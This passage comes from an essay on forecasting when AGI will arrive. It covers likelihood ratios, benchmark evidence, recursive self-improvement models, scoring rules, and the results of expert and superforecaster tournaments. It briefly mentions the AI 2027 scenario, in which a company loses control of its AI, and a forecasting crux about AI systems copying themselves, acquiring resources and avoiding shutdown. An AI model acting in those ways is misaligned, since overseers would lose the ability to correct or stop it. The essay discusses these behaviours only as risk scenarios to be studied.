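If the three rows are independent, the sceptical reader multiplies her ratios to get 4.5 and moves from 8% to 28%. The receptive reader gets 48 and moves to 81%.

### Evidence that overlaps

The three rows are probably far from independent. They describe many of the same models, which share similar training and are particularly good at code and other work that a computer can check. If that one strength explains all three rows, a forecaster should count little more than the strongest of them. The receptive reader would then end at 26%, lower than the 28% the sceptical reader reached by multiplying all three together. So the two readers could disagree more about how many separate results there are than about what each result means.

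Forecasters can also count growth in spending and computing power twice. Some versions of Davidson's prior already include this growth, so a forecaster who starts from one of them shouldn't treat the growth as new evidence.

Selective reporting weakens the evidence further. Suppose each benchmark has a 40% chance of being saturated within a year if AGI is near and a 5% chance if it isn't. Saturation of a benchmark chosen in advance would have a likelihood ratio of 8. But if a company runs 20 such benchmarks, all independent, and announces only its successes, there is a 64% chance of at least one success even if AGI is far away, and a near certainty if it is near. Learning that there was at least one success has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. This is a reason to prefer measures that someone outside the company chose in advance and reports regardless of the results.

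A benchmark score can also rise for reasons unrelated to ability. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

Sceptics add that gains on tests don't carry over to useful work. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam argues that the models' performance on OpenAI's real research tasks has been flat. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that Astra is AGI, as the newspaper Expansión reported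 in *AGI has arrived* (September 2026).

These objections affect the forecast differently. If Naam is right about research tasks, that is evidence against AGI arriving soon, because the fastest forecasts depend on progress on those tasks. The gap between code and downloads is weaker evidence. Organisations were slow to benefit from electric motors that already worked well, so a similar gap might appear even if AGI were close. Even if Marcus is right about Astra, AGI may not be far away, since the successor to a system that falls short in 2026 could succeed in 2030.

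### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Many forecasts of very early dates assume that AI will accelerate AI research, which will produce better AI, which will accelerate research again. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong this loop has to be for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computing power for training.

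Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers find ways to reach the same level of capability with less computing power. By one measure, the computing needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Higher efficiency affects future progress directly, because earlier discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find. It also produces more capable AI, which helps find the next improvement. Acceleration sustains itself if

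***x* + *y* × *z* > 1**

where *x* is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements that follows directly from a 1% rise in efficiency. The percentage change in AI capability from the same rise is *y*, and *z* is the percentage change in the rate of improvements from a 1% rise in capability.

As a hypothetical example, if *x* is 0.3, *y* is 0.8 and *z* is 0.5, the total, *x* + *yz*, is 0.7. AI then speeds up research, but each round of improvement adds proportionally less than the last, so growth slows unless companies keep adding people and computers. If *z* doubles to 1, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates even without those additions.

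Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI progress to accelerate in a self-sustaining way, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall AI capability, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the increase per point since coding agents appeared is 9%. They conclude that the acceleration isn't self-sustaining now, but that the effect has been growing and might cross the threshold in the near future. The 9% is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and they stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

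Even a strong loop could weaken again. AI systems might lack the judgment to choose good research questions, leaving human researchers as the bottleneck. Or a company might run out of computing power for experiments, and then better ideas wouldn't help much until it could test them.

A figure below the threshold is a good reason to doubt claims that a runaway acceleration has already begun, but it should barely change a forecast of AGI by 2036. Even if AGI arrives by then, the loop might well be too weak to sustain itself ten years earlier. AGI might also arrive without a self-sustaining loop, because the outside inputs have been growing quickly and could continue to.

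A self-sustaining loop might not be enough for transformative AI either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that matter for most of the economy. The narrow ones could improve rapidly while the broad ones lag. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) also questions the common inference that superintelligence in every domain would soon follow once AI research is automated. He observes that AI companies once set themselves apart by pursuing general intelligence but have converged on coding and AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

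Better data would help more than further argument. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI systems produce. The share of advances would be stronger evidence than the share of code AI writes, because a system can write most of the code without contributing any of the ideas.

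### Detailed scenarios

Detail can persuade people even when it isn't evidence. *AI 2027* tells a month-by-month story in which a leading company automates its own research and loses control of the result. It presents this story as one path drawn from a model. Ord's essay for Forethought explains that 2027 had once been Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, but that by the time of writing it had become an illustrative early case. Many media outlets nonetheless reported it as a precise prediction.

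A story like this can lead readers into the conjunction fallacy. If a scenario has 12 turns, each with a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all 12 happen is 1.4%. Readers who find every turn plausible may not notice how small the combined chance is.

A scenario has a likelihood ratio close to 1 if a skilled writer could have written an equally convincing one whether or not AGI was near. It can still be useful, because writing out the steps makes its authors state assumptions that others can challenge. If they can't get from the present to AGI in 2027 without assuming something absurd, that counts against the date. Readers can also check a dated scenario's forecasts against events as they happen.

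The chance of AGI by a given date is the total probability of all the paths that lead to it by then, so one improbable path is not a good reason to dismiss early AGI. Any path described in as much detail as this one is improbable, including one in which AGI takes until 2080.

### Multiplying many steps

Some sceptics list everything that would have to happen before transformative AI arrives and multiply the probabilities. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give a combined probability of 11%. This corrects for the appeal of a good story, but it can produce estimates that are much too low, because the calculation is right only if the steps are independent and all necessary.

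Suppose AGI is equally likely to be an easy problem, where each of ten steps has a 98% chance of success, or a hard one, where each has a 62% chance. Each step has an 80% chance overall, but success at one step is a sign that the problem is easy, so the chance of completing all ten is 41%, not the 11% it would be if the steps were independent. If the steps are independent but half of all failures at any step have a workaround, each step's chance rises to 90% and the chance of completing all ten rises to 35%.

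In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied the probabilities of a chain of steps to estimate a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. They gave a 60% chance to finding the necessary algorithms, 40% to AI learning tasks fast enough and 16% to running it cheaply enough, and included further steps such as building enough chips. The combined probability of the technical and industrial steps was about 1%. They then gave a 38% chance that no event such as war or regulation would derail progress, which reduced the total to 0.4%.

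Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that the steps weren't independent, so they gave each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. Their 46% for chip production, for example, would have been much lower without the assumption of cheap and capable AI. This procedure is correct but hard to carry out. By the later steps, a forecaster has to imagine a world where several improbable breakthroughs have already happened, and may still be picturing the present one.

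One critic questioned whether all the steps were necessary, since success in one area can make up for failure in another. Much better algorithms, for example, would reduce the need for efficient chips. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by requiring every one of them to be above average. If the quantities are independent and symmetrical, the sum has a 50% chance of being above average, but the chance that all five are is 1 in 32. He also expected AI to transform the world before it could match people at everything. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's standard excluded AGI that was superhuman but expensive, or cheap but uneven, so their estimate is a poor guide to how likely AI is to meet a less demanding definition of transformative AI.

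The 0.4% forecast also implies a very large update. Davidson's distribution puts roughly 9% or 10% on AGI by 2043. To get from there to 0.4%, a forecaster would need evidence that is about 26 times more likely if AGI doesn't arrive by then than if it does. The definitions differ, which explains some of the gap, but a very low forecast can also require strong evidence.

### An experiment in resolving the disagreement

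If people disagree mainly because they have seen different evidence, they should agree more after sharing it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this on a related question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The results are only indirect evidence about timelines, because the question is about risk rather than when AI will reach a given level.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The organisers gave participants incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't engaged properly with the arguments about AI.

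The institute therefore ran a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

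The two groups' forecasts ended almost as far apart as they began. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Several of the concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the public and political response to AI that spring, not the sceptics' arguments. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200. The organisers chose participants who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general, but lack of engagement is no longer a good explanation for the gap.

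The participants also looked for cruxes, which in this project were questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts. The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, reduce a typical pair's disagreement by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

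A positive finding from METR would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, a likelihood ratio of about 10. But the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance. Most of the expected agreement came from the other outcome, in which METR would find nothing of the kind by 2030 and the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to about 23%. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress, which people often argue about, made even less difference.

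The groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Their estimates of the chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

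Rosenberg and colleagues think much of the remaining disagreement was about how to reason. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from the many species that died out after more intelligent humans arrived. In the terms used here, the groups had chosen different reference classes, so they had different priors.

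Sceptics and concerned participants also disagreed about which outcome required a long chain of steps. Sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and found the combination unlikely, while concerned participants did the same with the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. Multiplying probabilities can't settle which outcome should be the default.

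## Checking forecasts: scoring rare events and the record on AI

Eight weeks of argument barely moved the sceptics and the concerned participants towards each other. Outcomes might settle the disagreement, as they do for everyday questions. Anyone who keeps a record for a year can check whether it rains on 30% of the days when a weather forecaster says 30%. Forecasts of rare events are much harder to grade, because a forecast can be ten times too high and still get nearly the same score as a perfect one.

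### What a wrong forecast costs

Suppose an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*. Her expected Brier score is

***p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²**

Even a perfect forecaster's expected score includes the first part, *p*(1 − *p*), because she can't know whether the event will happen. The second part is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. If the true probability is 1% and a forecaster says 10%, the penalty is 0.09², or 0.0081. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on a public leaderboard, a gap of 0.02. Making the tenfold error on every question would add less than half that gap to a forecaster's expected score.

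Luck can easily hide a penalty this small. If 100 independent questions each have a true probability of 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens. At 3% each, the chance is 5%. A record of 100 questions without an event is therefore 7.7 times as likely at 1% as at 3%, which is decent evidence for the lower figure. But even if the true probability is 3%, someone who always says 1% has about a 19% chance of getting a better Brier score over 100 questions than someone who always says 3%, and about a 23% chance of tying.

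*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) told language models that the Brier score has two key components, calibration and resolution. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster who gives 1% to each of 100 events, one of which happens, has perfect calibration and no resolution. If three happen, she may still be well calibrated, because three or more would happen by chance 8% of the time if 1% was the right probability for each.

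### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so lower is again better. If an event happens, a forecast of 10% scores 2.3, a forecast of 1% scores 4.6 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 6.9. The Brier scores for the same forecasts are 0.81, 0.98 and 0.998, so the last two are almost equal.

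Both scores are proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she really believes. They penalize mistakes differently. The table gives the expected penalty when the true probability is 1%.

| Forecast | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 0.0004 | 0.009 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |

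On average, the Brier score favors someone who calls a 1% risk impossible over someone who calls it 3%, while the logarithmic score favors the second person. The Brier ranking is a poor incentive if the risk is a catastrophe, since the first person would never prepare for it.

The logarithmic score is also directly connected to Bayes' rule, because the difference between two forecasters' total scores on independent questions is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their forecasts. Over 100 questions where the event doesn't happen, the person who says 1% beats the person who says 3% by 2.04, and e²·⁰⁴ is 7.7, the ratio calculated above.

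With this score, one surprise can dominate a forecaster's whole record. A forecaster who says 0% once and is wrong can never recover, so organisers who use it have to set a lowest permitted forecast. If no event happens, the score can't add to what the outcomes show about whether a forecaster was right about a small risk or just lucky.

### Scoring forecasts before anyone knows the outcome

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity, included questions about 2100. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates. They couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for the distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict what other skilled forecasters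 will say and earn more the closer they come.

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting another group's answer. If everyone expects the other group to look for the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to look for the truth too. This gives people a reason to work hard on a question whose answer nobody can check, but it also rewards them for predicting a shared mistake. In the taxicab problem, where the correct answer is 41% and the median answer is 80%, a participant who understood Bayes' rule and wanted the prize would answer 80%. Reciprocal scoring is therefore a poor safeguard against base-rate neglect unless the other group is known to avoid that error.

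The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, uses a related method in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panelists would eventually choose each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a probability. Comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show that it corrected the report after critics objected.

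Very different beliefs can produce the same 23%. One forecaster may think there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that every panelist chooses that description. Another may be sure that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of panelists will call it rapid, which leaves no chance that a majority will. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) argues that even the question's "slow" description comes close to AGI. A respondent who expected much less than that had no accurate option to choose.

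Short-term indicators are another substitute. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes tournaments that hold participants accountable for short-term accuracy while testing new ways to advance long-term debates. One of its examples is a war between great powers in the 2030s that kills at least 600 million people. Waiting for the outcome is a bad way to find out who was right, so forecasters need earlier questions whose answers would distinguish people who expect such a war from those who don't.

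Good indicators are hard to find, because even people who disagree widely about the outcome may make similar forecasts of the indicator. Suppose one person gives a 50% chance to AGI by 2036 and another gives 8%. They agree that some result in 2030 has an 80% chance if AGI is coming by 2036 and a 30% chance if it isn't. The first person should forecast the result at 55% and the second at 34%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio in favour of the first person is only 1.6. It would take about five independent results like this to favour the first person by 10 to 1.

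### How the 2022 tournament did on AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the participants' forecasts with what happened, including on four tests of AI. Three were sets of questions: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

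| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *Average* | *9.7%* | *24.6%* |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The evidence that the superforecasters trusted base rates too much is weaker than it appears from the table.

Four results are a small sample, and they are closely related. If they were independent, we could multiply their probabilities, and the chance of all four would be 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters' forecasts and 1 in 500 using the experts', a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. But all four depend on language models improving quickly after 2022. If that was a single surprise, the ratio is little more than the largest of the four, 3.7 for the Olympiad. So the tournament gives some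 reason to prefer the experts' judgment about AI, but much less than four independent results would.

The forecasts of climate technology help distinguish between the remaining explanations. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. Both groups expected too much progress on both questions, and the superforecasters came closer.

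That pattern would fit if superforecasters generally expect technology to change more slowly than specialists do, which would make their forecasts more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. Ignorance of AI may well have made their AI forecasts worse, but it can't explain why they did better on climate technology. The experts' knowledge wasn't enough to get AI right either, since they also gave the results only about a 25% chance on average.

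If the superforecasters did rely on a base rate of slow change, their mistake may have been the choice of reference class. By 2022, a forecaster could have taken a base rate from how quickly AI systems had mastered earlier benchmarks instead of from how quickly the world usually changes.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that persisted. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still didn't beat the trend rule.

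We also can't use these scores to decide whose view of the long-term risks to trust. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity. People who worry about AI therefore can't cite the Olympiad result, nor can sceptics cite the superforecasters' reputation, as proof that accurate forecasters agree with them.

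The next questions come due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups expected that outcome.

### AI 2027, behind schedule and then ahead

People who expect AGI soon have made errors in the other direction. When the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress had been slower than predicted. In its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), the group also forecast the full automation of coding about three to five years later than in its previous model.

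Critics took the delay as vindication. In November 2025, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. He gave no probability. Read literally, his claim is a forecast of 0%, which would receive an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score if it turned out to be wrong.

The group's forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shortened the group's timelines slightly more.

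A much larger change followed in November, when METR published a review of internal data that Anthropic had shared with it over about 11 weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes the main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's staff disagreed among themselves about some of the conclusions, and Anthropic's redactions limited what they could publish. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

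In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI Futures Project's response that, if METR is right, the acceleration caused by AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, moved his median for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. All the group's forecasters now expect such a system in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

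This is a large update to base mostly on one report. If Lifland had previously given a 20% chance to arrival by the end of 2027, for example, raising it to 50% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting and others are only now catching up with evidence they should have used months earlier.

Even people who follow AI closely had expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given an acceleration of this kind about a 4% chance. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If METR's estimate holds up, forecasters known for short timelines can underestimate progress too.

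Benchmark results may not apply to AI work in general. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the *AI 2027* scenario with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. He finds that between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer must be able to mark the result as a success or failure.

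METR and Naam are looking at different companies and different kinds of work, so both could be right. AI seems to be ahead of the scenario on well-specified tasks at Anthropic and behind it on messier work at OpenAI. Comparable figures for real work at Anthropic would do more to resolve the disagreement than another benchmark, but Naam says the company hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

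Crowds of forecasters have also revised their dates. On Metaculus, the community's date for "weakly general AI", a less demanding milestone than AGI, moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. Moving a date later isn't necessarily a sign of error. Someone who gives an event a constant 2% chance each year has a median date about 34 years away, and that date moves a year later with every year the event doesn't happen. A delay is evidence of earlier overconfidence only if it is larger than we would expect from the forecaster's own distribution.

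### The latest expert dates and their conditions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP's forecasts from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked how likely it was that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and when they would agree if they did.

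The median expert gave an 80% chance and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. News reports can easily turn this into "experts expect AGI by 2050", but that date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives the typical expert a chance of only about 40% by 2050. The date at which the chance passes 50% is roughly 2057. (Both figures are approximate, because they combine the medians of separate answers.)

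A forecaster who started from Davidson's distribution, which gives about 11% by 2050, would need a likelihood ratio of about 5 to reach 40%. That is a moderate update, although Davidson defines AGI differently and doesn't require a panel to agree.

In 2022, superforecasters were more doubtful about AI than experts were, but on these questions they no longer are. They expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9, the superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their average forecast for AI in 2040 by 0.39, compared with 0.20 for the experts.

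Both groups may still be underestimating short-term progress. Their median forecasts were that the longest software task any AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 would be about three and a half hours long. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR had already estimated just over three hours for a version of Claude Mythos.

AI Impacts surveys a much larger group, researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the newest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The 1,580 respondents answered in December 2024. They gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts calls this high-level machine intelligence. In the 2016 survey the date was 2061,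 so the time until the 50% date fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years.

The date has some obvious weaknesses. Only about 10% of the invited researchers responded, and according to the survey paper, the sample probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. The researchers also answered before seeing what AI systems did in 2025 and 2026.

A more recent poll is too small to fill that gap. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. About 22% said AGI, defined by the intellectual abilities of a well-trained person, already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. But 52% thought AGI would require a fundamental discovery.

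### Two descriptions of full automation

The AI Impacts surveys give a reason to be cautious about all such dates. Some respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others estimate the same for every *occupation*. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is decades later in every round shown here.

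| Survey year | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked when occupations would be fully *automatable* and told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. One suggested explanation for the gap is that automating occupations takes longer because companies have to adopt the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise says that the question about occupations requires economic deployment as well as capability. This misreads the question, but respondents may have misread it in the same way, which would explain part of the gap.

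The order of the questions may explain more of the gap between the estimates for "every occupation" and "every task". Before respondents estimated a date for every occupation, the survey asked them about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and about a job that would be among the last to go. Those examples bring specific obstacles to mind, while "every task" is more abstract and might make people think of how quickly AI has been improving. Portfolio reports that the researchers say they don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and wording may contribute.

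The gap suggests that many respondents judge the description they are given rather than consult a settled distribution over dates. This resembles the way people judged Tom W. by his sketch, but it isn't proof of base-rate neglect, since nobody knows the correct date and the survey gave no base rate. The two questions also went to different people, so the gap doesn't show that any one person gave inconsistent answers. Still, a change of wording can move the survey's date further than eight years of AI progress moved it.

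The method of calculation adds further uncertainty. Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that analysts must fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgment. Some respondents also give the year in which the probability reaches a stated level, while others give the probability for a stated year.

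Adamczewski dealt with the conflict between the answers about tasks and occupations by giving the two questions equal weight. With that weighting, the median expert in the 2023 data gives only a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048. The widely reported figure of 50% by 2047 came from the question about tasks alone.
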